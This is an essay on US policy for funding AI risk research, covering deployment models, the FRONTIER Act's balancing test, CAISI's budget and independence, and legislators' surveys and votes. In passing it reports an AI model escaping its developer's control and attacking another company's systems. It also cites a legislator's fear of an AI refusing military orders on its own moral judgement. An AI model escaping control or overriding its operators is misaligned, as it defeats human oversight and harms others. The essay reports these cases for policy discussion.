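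Testing that exposes an AI system's failures can also discourage people from using it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. A published list of an AI system's failures could have the same effect unless it also shows how often people fail at the same task.

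Making an AI system more reliable may not be enough to get companies to adopt it. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) uses simulated companies to argue that a firm may reject a system with good average results if it must pay for a rare, very large loss. An insurer could take on that loss, but it would need data on how often such losses happen. This is a reason to fund the collection of data on incidents and failure rates, although a simulation is weak evidence about real companies.

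The case that risk research speeds adoption is strongest where a buyer is legally responsible for failures and can't test the system without outside help. It is weak for consumer chatbots, which spread quickly even though users didn't trust them much.

### When a study is worth the wait

Suppose a company has built an AI system that plans repairs on the electricity grid. If the system is sound, it will save the country $2 billion a month for 50 months. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden defect and will cause blackouts with a net cost of $8 billion a month. Researchers can study the system for six months at a cost of $100 million. They have an 80% chance of finding the defect if it exists, and they never raise a false alarm.

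Using the system can also expose the defect. Independently of the study, six months of use has a 75% chance of exposing it if every utility uses the system and a 50% chance if a tenth of them do. For simplicity, we assume that a defect nobody finds in the first six months goes unnoticed for the remaining 44 months.

If the utilities wait for the study, a sound system saves $88 billion over the remaining 44 months. There is a 2% chance that the system has the defect and the study misses it, which would cost $352 billion. The expected value is 0.9 × 88 − 0.02 × 352 − 0.1, or about $72.1 billion. The table compares this with other plans, in billions of dollars:

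| Plan | Utilities can switch the system off | Utilities cannot remove the system |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere without a study | 76.4 | 50.0 |
| Deploy everywhere and study meanwhile | 83.3 | 49.9 |
| Start with a tenth of utilities and study meanwhile | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Study first, then deploy if no defect appears | 72.1 | 72.1 |

If utilities can switch the system off, they should deploy it everywhere while studying it. Delaying deployment would lose six months of savings, while a defect would do limited damage before someone found it. The study is still worth almost $7 billion more than it costs.

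The answer changes if utilities have dismissed the engineers who used to plan the repairs and can't go back. Studying the system after everyone has installed it is then a waste of money, because nobody can act on the result. The best plan is to start with a tenth of the utilities, which limits the damage and still lets people learn something. If they learned nothing beyond what the study found, the plan's value would drop to $69.8 billion and waiting would be better. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a single company, which should prefer a pilot to waiting exactly when the expected value of what it learns exceeds the pilot's cost.

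The 10% chance of a defect is a guess, and the best choice depends on the actual chance. When utilities can't remove the system, deploying everywhere at once is best if the chance is below about 3%, starting small is best between 3% and 48%, and studying first is best between 48% and about 55%. Above 55%, the utilities should not deploy even if a study finds nothing.

The study also has to be quick. At a 10% risk, waiting for it is better than deploying the system everywhere immediately only if the study takes less than about 19 months. Research on a three-year university grant would finish too late for this system, though its methods might help with a later one.

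### Learning from use or in the laboratory

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), which NSF helped fund, assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however much they use the technology, and that some industries can't give it up after a disaster. Under these assumptions, adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong.

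Gans assumes instead that harm becomes visible only when people use the technology. In a model with two periods, let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in each period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, *μ* the chance that it is, and *δ* the weight given to the second period. If society can reverse its decision, adopting fully in the first period is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

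The last term is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. With *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and *δ* = 0.9, adoption is worthwhile up to a 32% chance of harm. If society could learn nothing from the first period, the limit would be 20%. The formula in the January 2024 draft gives 46% because of a sign error; the expression above is already negative at a 40% chance of harm.

Whether researchers can study a risk before deployment depends on the kind of harm. They can measure in a laboratory whether a chatbot helps novices with dangerous biology, and they should do so before release because the harm could be an epidemic. But a laboratory test can't show how students' study habits will change after several years with an AI tutor. Gans points out that such tests can miss the ways people adapt to a technology. For harms of this kind, public money may do more good if it pays for measurement during a limited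 release.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that limits how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. Of the policies they consider, this one gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned and the company bears too little of the harm. Since the limit depends on the regulator's own evidence, better measurement would let the regulator raise it sooner for a safe system.

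### What a foreign competitor changes

In the grid example, a Chinese company might win some of the utilities during a six-month American study. If utilities can't remove the system, studying first is still better than deploying everywhere as long as the Chinese company wins less than about 31% of them. Starting with a small deployment would lose fewer customers than waiting for the study to finish, so competition favours staged deployment over studying first.

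Competition pushes countries harder toward deployment if a rival's failure would hurt everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to build AI that can do all the cognitive work that people can. A country that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival deploys an unsafe system. The harm from the catastrophe therefore counts equally against deploying and waiting, and cancels out. In this model, both countries may rationally deploy a system that they expect to do more harm than good, and making the potential catastrophe worse does not deter them.

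This result depends on the assumptions that the loser gets almost nothing and that the rival will keep going regardless. It may not hold if one side's restraint affects the other's decision. Tan discusses a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025) in which both sides can agree before the race starts to be careful, if the danger outweighs the advantage of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another model, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which high risk rules out perpetual racing, but hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to slow down together. Research on the size of the risk and how to check what a rival has built could therefore make restraint easier.

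A country with a lead can also use some of it for safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the closest rival would take roughly a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its best models. In Gan's model, a developer can first put all its computing power into safety research and then resume development. Because its computing power keeps growing, a developer that waits a year can then proceed at the originally planned pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

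If safety research is as productive as the model assumes, the plan of this kind that sacrifices the least customer value spends 7.5 months on safety first and keeps the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling of roughly 1%. Customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can stay below the ceiling and finish within 12 months of the original schedule. Gan took the main numbers, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

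### The balancing test in the House draft

A legal test that weighs benefits against risks needs many of the same numbers. The U.S. House draft of the Great American AI Act defines risk mitigation as acceptable only if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a new model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion, so the model passes a cost-benefit test if the chance of causing it is below 0.2%. An auditor must therefore distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance. Even 1,500 similar models released without an epidemic would barely establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance was under 0.2%. Since developers release only a few frontier models a year, auditors would have to estimate the chance from indirect evidence, such as how much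 the model helps novices and how often people get around its safeguards.

The draft also does not specify which benefits count. The $20 billion might be the model's total value or only its advantage over the model that customers already use. An auditor who counts the total will approve riskier models. The definition is also unclear about whether to count a developer's profits or harm to people in other countries.

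A model can pass the test even if its developer skips cheap safeguards. If the chance of the epidemic is 0.1%, the expected harm is $10 billion, less than the $20 billion in benefits. Another $50 million of safeguards might halve the risk and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the definition does not clearly require them. A test that compared each safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents would require them.

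The draft has auditors assess mitigation separately for each category of catastrophic risk: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and escape from human control. If an auditor compared a model's benefits with the expected harm in each category on its own, a model with $20 billion in benefits and $10 billion of expected harm in each category would pass every comparison, even though its total expected harm of $30 billion would exceed its benefits.

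Large developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the act becoming law, long before most new university research could help. CAISI would also have to revoke an auditor's licence if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete. The sponsors chose private auditors because they consider such auditors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Being agile wouldn't give auditors the missing probabilities, but CAISI could fund research on them and publish a common method.

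LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill keeps the term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The sponsors' summary limits catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident and excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. An auditor would therefore also need to judge what an attacker could have done without the model, which makes research on how much AI helps attackers even more important.

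### Deploying first or slowing down

Supporters of early deployment argue that delay also causes harm. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared policies for self-driving cars and found that allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver usually saved more lives than waiting until they were almost perfect. In some scenarios, the difference was more than half a million lives over several decades. People who favour quick deployment make similar arguments about medicine and economic growth. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, add that the United States could fall behind competitors, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes.

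This is a strong argument against demanding perfection. But someone first has to show through measurement that the cars are 10% safer. The argument works best for accidents that happen one at a time, because regulators can recall a dangerous car after a few crashes. It works less well for a model that anyone can download, or for an AI system that its developer can no longer control.

Some critics of current policy believe research will achieve little unless the government also imposes binding rules or slows AI development. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the House draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it "falls short of the framework necessary to keep Americans safe", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems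 more powerful than GPT-4, so that developers and independent experts could write shared safety rules. Supporters of a pause argue that safety researchers can't catch up while the models they study keep changing.

Whether a pause or slowdown reduces the total risk depends on what researchers learn during it. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds time in which an existing model could cause harm and does not by itself make the next model safer.

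Industry groups object to some measurement methods as well as to rules. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said that the draft bill's audits and data-sharing requirements could endanger trade secrets. Most public research on test methods does not need a company's secrets, so this objection does not apply to it.

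### Research as a substitute for rules

Funding a study is easier than passing a rule, because nobody has to change their behaviour. Legislators can use research to look active while they postpone a harder decision. With acid rain, for example, Congress set up a national research programme in 1980, and in 1984 President Ronald Reagan proposed doubling research funding without proposing limits on power plant pollution. The programme spent more than $500 million over the decade, but its final assessment came too late to have much influence on the law Congress passed in 1990.

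The same law also shows why rules need measurement. It imposed an automatic fine for every ton a power plant emitted above what it was allowed. Regulators could tell which plants to fine only because the law also required plants to install instruments that recorded their emissions continuously.

Weak measurement already limits some AI laws. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but Bullock reports that xAI complies with a bare-bones document that describes its practices only in general terms. The state has no realistic way to demand more. A federal agency with technical expertise could set minimum standards for these documents, and Bullock argues that the government should start building this expertise now because it can't do so during a crisis.

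Measuring AI risks also doesn't ensure that developers act on the results. The House draft would let the government fine developers up to $1 million a day for violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But Bullock finds it unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor, handed over its records and then ignored the auditor's advice. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the draft is "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

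The charge of delay is more serious because the draft would also bar states from specifically regulating AI model development for three years. Roll Call reports that ARI, the first signer of the April letter asking for more NIST funding, ran advertisements urging Trahan to oppose such a ban. Evidently, at least one leading supporter of research funding does not see it as a substitute for state laws.

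The acid rain law could require continuous monitoring because the instruments already existed. No instrument yet measures whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a rule that depends on that measurement will be hard to enforce for some time. But regulators can already check whether a developer reported a serious incident, kept its test records or let an auditor see them. Congress could require all three now and fund the research that harder rules would need. It could also set a date for a provisional rule to take effect even if the research is unfinished, so that the research doesn't become an excuse for delay.

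## How legislators weigh the choice

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI. The committee's chairman, its senior Democrat and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, all wanted more. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it before a vote, according to Roll Call.

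Obernolte argued that $20 million would not cover all the responsibilities the bill gives CAISI. He admitted that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed, but he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, had a more political reason for waiting. He said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", but he did not want the committee to "undermine future progress on the bill". He did not say whose votes a larger amount might lose, but other House Republicans seem the most likely, because their leaders have for years discouraged floor votes on bills that authorize new spending without cutting an older authorization.

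Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). At a hearing in July, Kratsios also agreed that CAISI could use more money, because the people it needs for testing can earn far more at companies. Obernolte repeated his estimate of about $100 million a year, but Kratsios gave no figure in FedScoop's account.

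### What the unanimous vote shows

The vote is good evidence that both parties on the committee want a permanent government centre that tests AI models. Their support was not obvious a year earlier, when Lutnick had just renamed the centre and rewritten its mission.

The vote is poor evidence of how much members would spend, because none of them had to take money from something else, such as prisons or weather satellites. At least six members who voted on another AI bill that day did not vote on this one. A vote on Obernolte's amendment would have revealed a little more, though the amendment would only have changed a funding ceiling. Votes on appropriations bills are more informative, because House rules generally require a member who wants more for one programme to cut another in the same bill.

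The House Science Committee's record of the meeting shows that members adopted amendments by voice vote giving CAISI several more tasks, including research on interpretability, standards for AI agents, and tracking how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. The amendments added no money for this work. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, withdrew her proposal for assessments of AI's safety for children.

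Members disagreed more openly about NSF and data centres. In recorded votes, the committee rejected Democratic proposals to write into law an NSF programme that builds up AI research at minority-serving colleges and to allow up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools. Luz Rivas, a Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use if she offered an amendment about their effects on nearby communities. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume the committee would adopt their ideas.

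So the committee's members agree much more on studying security flaws in AI models than on studying other harms. A legislator can sincerely support research on AI risks without wanting NIST to study how a data centre affects a town's water supply.

### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

The largest experiment on what gets legislators interested in AI took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), two political scientists and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI.

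Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest, the control, gave only background on the think tank. Each message also emphasized either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a shorter account of the study, includes among its examples a story about growing competition with China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

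Schiff and Schiff measured clicks on links in the emails and whether anyone registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices responded more in legislatures with longer sessions and larger staffs, and in states that had done less on AI.

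These are relative increases. If 5% of the control offices had clicked, a 34% increase would raise that to 6.7%, so most offices would still not have clicked.

A click is weak evidence of a legislator's views on spending. It takes a second, an aide may have done it, and a legislator who wants to stop an AI bill has as much reason to read about AI as one who wants to pass it. State legislators also don't set NIST's budget. The experiment shows that a story about harm can draw legislators' attention to AI, but that attention may lead to a new rule, a grant or nothing.

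Attention also may not change what legislators do. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures. Lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators policy expertise on bills already moving through the legislature, and this had no significant effect on the positions those legislators took in public. Information may matter more when a subject is new and members have no position on it, but AI is no longer such a subject in Congress.

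### Surveys of legislators and officials

After the email experiment, the same researchers asked state legislators directly. Only 129 of 7,355 took part, about 2%. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report these answers, among others:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern that innovators should take more seriously | 76% | 70% |
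| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |

For the first question, the alternative answer was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks will not be too hard to address. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to asking legislators to weigh risk against innovation. Large majorities of both parties chose the answer about risk, but the question didn't involve money.

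In two other results, Democrats and Republicans had similar levels of support for funding AI research and development, but Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. If members of Congress felt the same way, Republicans would find it easier to fund NSF grants to universities than government testers at CAISI. The administration's FY2027 request would instead increase CAISI's budget and cut NSF's by more than half. Attitudes to AI probably don't predict positions on NSF's budget well, because that dispute is also about universities and total federal spending.

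The sample is so small that it could miss a real difference between the parties. It included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap would have to be about 18 points to be unlikely to result from chance. Support for research funding that looks "similar" could therefore differ by ten points between them. Legislators who answered a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than the 98% who did not.

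*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% after ChatGPT's release, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Officials from both parties expected similar harms and benefits but differed more about policy. Across both surveys, 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt well enough informed. That is a reason to fund work that improves knowledge of AI governance, but it doesn't mean the officials would vote for the funding.

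The newest polls are smaller or less direct. Forty members of Ohio's 132-seat legislature answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. Most used AI in their own work, but they were unsure how the country should regulate it or who should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

Pollsters in Washington mostly reach congressional aides, who do much of the work on bills but don't vote on them. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of aides in one survey wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules, with almost no difference between the parties, while 37% wanted only federal rules. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the average age of congressional aides at 27. Young aides may know more about AI than the members they work for.

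### Counting bills and coding speeches

Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills, found 3,124 that were clearly about AI, and used a language model to classify them, with people checking its work. Of these bills, 61.7% were regulatory. One in four was purely procedural, setting up a task force, study or report without creating substantive policy. The remaining bills, about 13%, promoted AI.

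This partly supports the suspicion that legislators commission studies to avoid harder decisions, but most AI bills proposed rules. Commissioning a report is also much cheaper than funding research, and a state task force may interview experts for six months without measuring anything new.

Langehennig and Roney put each bill in one category, so a bill that both regulates and promotes AI has to count as one or the other. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, lets a speech count as describing both a threat and an opportunity. A language model coded the speeches without being told the speaker's party, which made it less likely to code a politician by reputation. The categories for policy responses were regulation, investment, training and compensation. None was specific to research on risk, so even this more flexible method can't measure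 support for it separately.

Hearings are harder to interpret because the committee chooses the witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony by 21 people at six Senate Judiciary hearings in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. One researcher grouped the testimony into themes. These themes help show which descriptions of AI senators heard, but the Judiciary Committee does not fund NIST or NSF, and a senator who questions a witness about danger may never vote on a research budget.

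Jacobson and colleagues learned more by following particular bills through debates and votes. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias and asked only for public access to information about how it worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

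Two Colorado bills show a similar difference. A 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, academics were the largest group of witnesses on a facial recognition bill, which won more Republican support even though its rules were stricter. Two bills are too few to show that the academics' testimony explains the added Republican support, but Democrats and Republicans in the survey also ranked academics equally high as advisers on AI's ethical and social effects.

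Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever policy area offers the least resistance. The CAISI bill fits this description well. It changes "Standards" in the centre's name to "Security", and Babin presented it as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead. This framing probably made the 29 to 0 vote possible. It may also explain why the bill leaves out child safety, which is harder to present as national security.

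### From the Senate's roadmap to the bills of 2026

In May 2024, the four senators in the Senate AI Working Group included research on risk in a much larger plan to promote AI. Democrats Chuck Schumer (then majority leader) and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young published a roadmap calling for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. They wanted to harness "the full potential of AI while minimizing the risks".

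The $32 billion figure came from a 2021 commission on AI and national security, which started with an estimated $1 billion in FY2020 and proposed doubling it every year for five years. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that spending had reached only about $3 billion by FY2023. Spending caps for the next two fiscal years made further increases very difficult, so the senators proposed to classify the money as emergency spending, which would have exempted it from the caps.

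The senators' AI roadmap put risk research on the same list as computing for universities, robotics and prizes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024) lists testing facilities at NIST and the AI Safety Institute among the items to fund. Rounds defended the total by saying it would "pay dividends to the taxpayers" and pointing to Chinese spending, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024). A senator could therefore support the roadmap without deciding whether risk research mattered more than robotics.

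IBM's chief executive praised the plan, but Miller and Hendrix (2024) found in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that most reactions were negative. Congress never provided the money, and CAISI's funding was still capped at $10 million in FY2026. The VCU Wilder School, citing the Brennan Center, counts more than 150 AI bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024, none of which became law.

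The next big fight, in 2025, was over state AI laws. Republicans put a ten-year limit on them into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin overstates support for state regulation. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the limit's main supporter, but then abandoned it. After the compromise failed, Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove the limit.

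A senator could oppose both the moratorium and more money for NIST, so the vote is almost no guide to senators' views on research funding. It does show that Republicans disagreed about what should come first. *A view from DC*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that Obernolte had seen the moratorium as a way to give Congress time to work out what to do. Blackburn's reversal annoyed committee leaders so much that her bills, including one on children's online safety, became much less likely to pass.

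Obernolte's 2026 draft with Trahan pairs a higher authorization for CAISI with the three-year ban on state laws about AI model development. This gives each side something, but a Democrat who wants more testing may have to vote against the draft to protect a state law. The smaller CAISI bill leaves state laws alone, which may be part of the reason it won every vote in committee.

By early December, Congress had passed neither the CAISI bill nor the FRONTIER Act. In April, only 11% of senior congressional aides (5% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans) thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). In a 2024 Punchbowl News survey, 13% had expected AI regulation that year. Aides who doubted that Congress would pass a law may still have wanted one.

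### Members who differ from their leaders

Obernolte wants almost four times the $27 million that the administration requested for CAISI. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) describes him as working closely with the AI industry, so his position is hard to explain if research money is mainly a way to slow AI down.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, goes further in supporting regulation. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced models to take part. "There needs to be legislation on this," he told Raw Story (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). Other Republican senators are closer to the White House's position. At a public discussion in April, Steve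 Daines, Bernie Moreno, Tim Sheehy and Cynthia Lummis broadly agreed that Washington should pre-empt the states with a national policy that encourages development (The Washington Times, 2026).

Democrats are divided over the states' role in regulating AI. Trahan, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters back the House draft bill, which would override some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. Democratic state lawmakers have been sharing bill language and notes on industry lobbying in a private group chat, which Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes as an effort to shape national standards from the state level.

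Members also mean very different things by risk. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reproduces a news report of a House subcommittee's discussion in April. At that meeting, the Democrat James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and the Republican William Timmons asked about pornographic images of real people. John McGuire, another Republican, feared that an AI system might stop the US military from using lethal force because it had reached its own moral conclusion. Many alignment researchers would see McGuire's concern as a question of whether people can control a system, but a developer might call the same refusal a safeguard. All three members could vote for "AI safety research" and still disagree about what it should achieve.

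### China, incidents and campaign money

Legislators use competition with China to justify both research and deployment. In his statement at the June meeting, Babin praised American investment and warned about China's before turning to the CAISI bill. Legislators can also agree on measures against China that involve no AI research. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill to keep advanced American chips out of China, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Competition with China probably makes legislators more willing to fund CAISI's security work and testing of Chinese models than studies of, say, AI's effects on teenagers.

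Legislators may cite an AI incident in support of a position they already held. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped the company's control and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte told Kratsios the next day that this "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". But a month earlier he had already asked for $100 million, so the incident can't have been his original reason.

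Subramanyam responded with a clearer change, proposing a rule on containing AI models. He wanted to add the language to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. After an incident, legislators can easily describe what a company should have done, but the research that might have prevented it is harder to identify and takes longer to produce results.

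Campaign money is also mostly about rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes policies it thinks would stifle AI, had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). The amount it raised was larger than NIST's whole AI budget. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. They are copying the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Punchbowl News reported in February that Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state races.

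Two former House members, one from each party, set up rival groups to support candidates who want stronger AI rules (Urwin, 2026, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). The Democrat, Brad Carson, also co-founded ARI, the first signer of the April letter asking Congress for more NIST funding. So some of the people lobbying for research money are also raising campaign money to support regulation.

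Leading the Future's stated mission is compatible with more research at NIST, since the group argues for national standards and safeguards, which somebody would have to develop. Its spending probably affects research funding indirectly, when a bill combines that funding with rules its donors oppose. The spending might also make members of Congress less willing to become known for working on AI risk at all, though voting records would not show this.

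Lobbyists focused more on Congress in the spring, after the White House published its legislative framework and left members to carry it out or block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026). CAISI's main obstacle, however, may be the subcommittee's spending ceiling, which applies even if no AI company objects.

### What voters want

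Voters are worried about AI and want the government to act. In July 2026, voters in politically competitive areas overwhelmingly supported a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test for models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Half of employed Democrats were worried, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

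Neither result measures support for research spending. The question about a safety test comes closest, because someone would have to develop the test and CAISI is an obvious candidate. But voters who like the idea may expect companies to pay for it. People also tend to approve of protection when a pollster doesn't mention the cost. A better poll would ask whether voters want the government to spend another $90 million on testing AI models, on cancer research or on neither.

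Public concern seems to reach members of Congress, but only on some topics. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* compared changes over time in how the public and federal policymakers discussed AI. When the public paid more attention to AI, policymakers tended to follow, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side. Public discussion of ethics did not lead policymakers to talk more about ethics. If that is still true, the worry about jobs in the Annenberg survey is more likely to lead to proposals for retraining workers than to a larger budget for research on what AI models can do.

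## Whether a government research body can stay independent

More money for research on what AI models can do would add little to public knowledge if the government kept the results to itself. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the story to The Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter.

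Independence can mean three things for a body like CAISI. It is independent of the White House if its scientists can choose their methods and publish their results without a political appointee's approval. It is independent of the companies it tests if it can publish unfavorable results about one product without losing access to the next. It is independent of any one school of thought if researchers who disagree about which risks matter can all compete for its funding.

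### The White House and CAISI's reports

Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed in October. Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men. According to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

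The Associated Press relied on two former officials who would not give their names. The Information's sources included a White House official, who attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The arrangement probably exists, since people on both sides describe it in much the same way. Neither account shows that anyone has altered a finding.

CAISI also lacks a permanent leader who could resist pressure. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has since also been CAISI's acting director.

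By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI still issues draft guidance, so the halt seems to apply to results about particular models. There is a reasonable case for withholding some of these results, because a report that a model is good at breaking into hospital networks would also interest criminals. But CAISI could leave out the dangerous details and still publish scores and methods, as it did for DeepSeek in May.

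The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Both could happen, since a president who finds CAISI useful has reason to fund it and to control what it publishes.

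NIST went through a similar dispute in the early 1950s, when it was still the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists found that a battery additive called AD-X2 did not work. The manufacturer complained to politicians, and in 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin. Weeks said the scientists "discount entirely the play of the marketplace". Other scientists protested, Weeks reinstated Astin, and a National Academy of Sciences committee later confirmed that the additive was worthless.

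Astin kept his job partly because outsiders could repeat the battery tests and check who was right, but nobody outside the government can repeat an unpublished test of an unreleased AI model.

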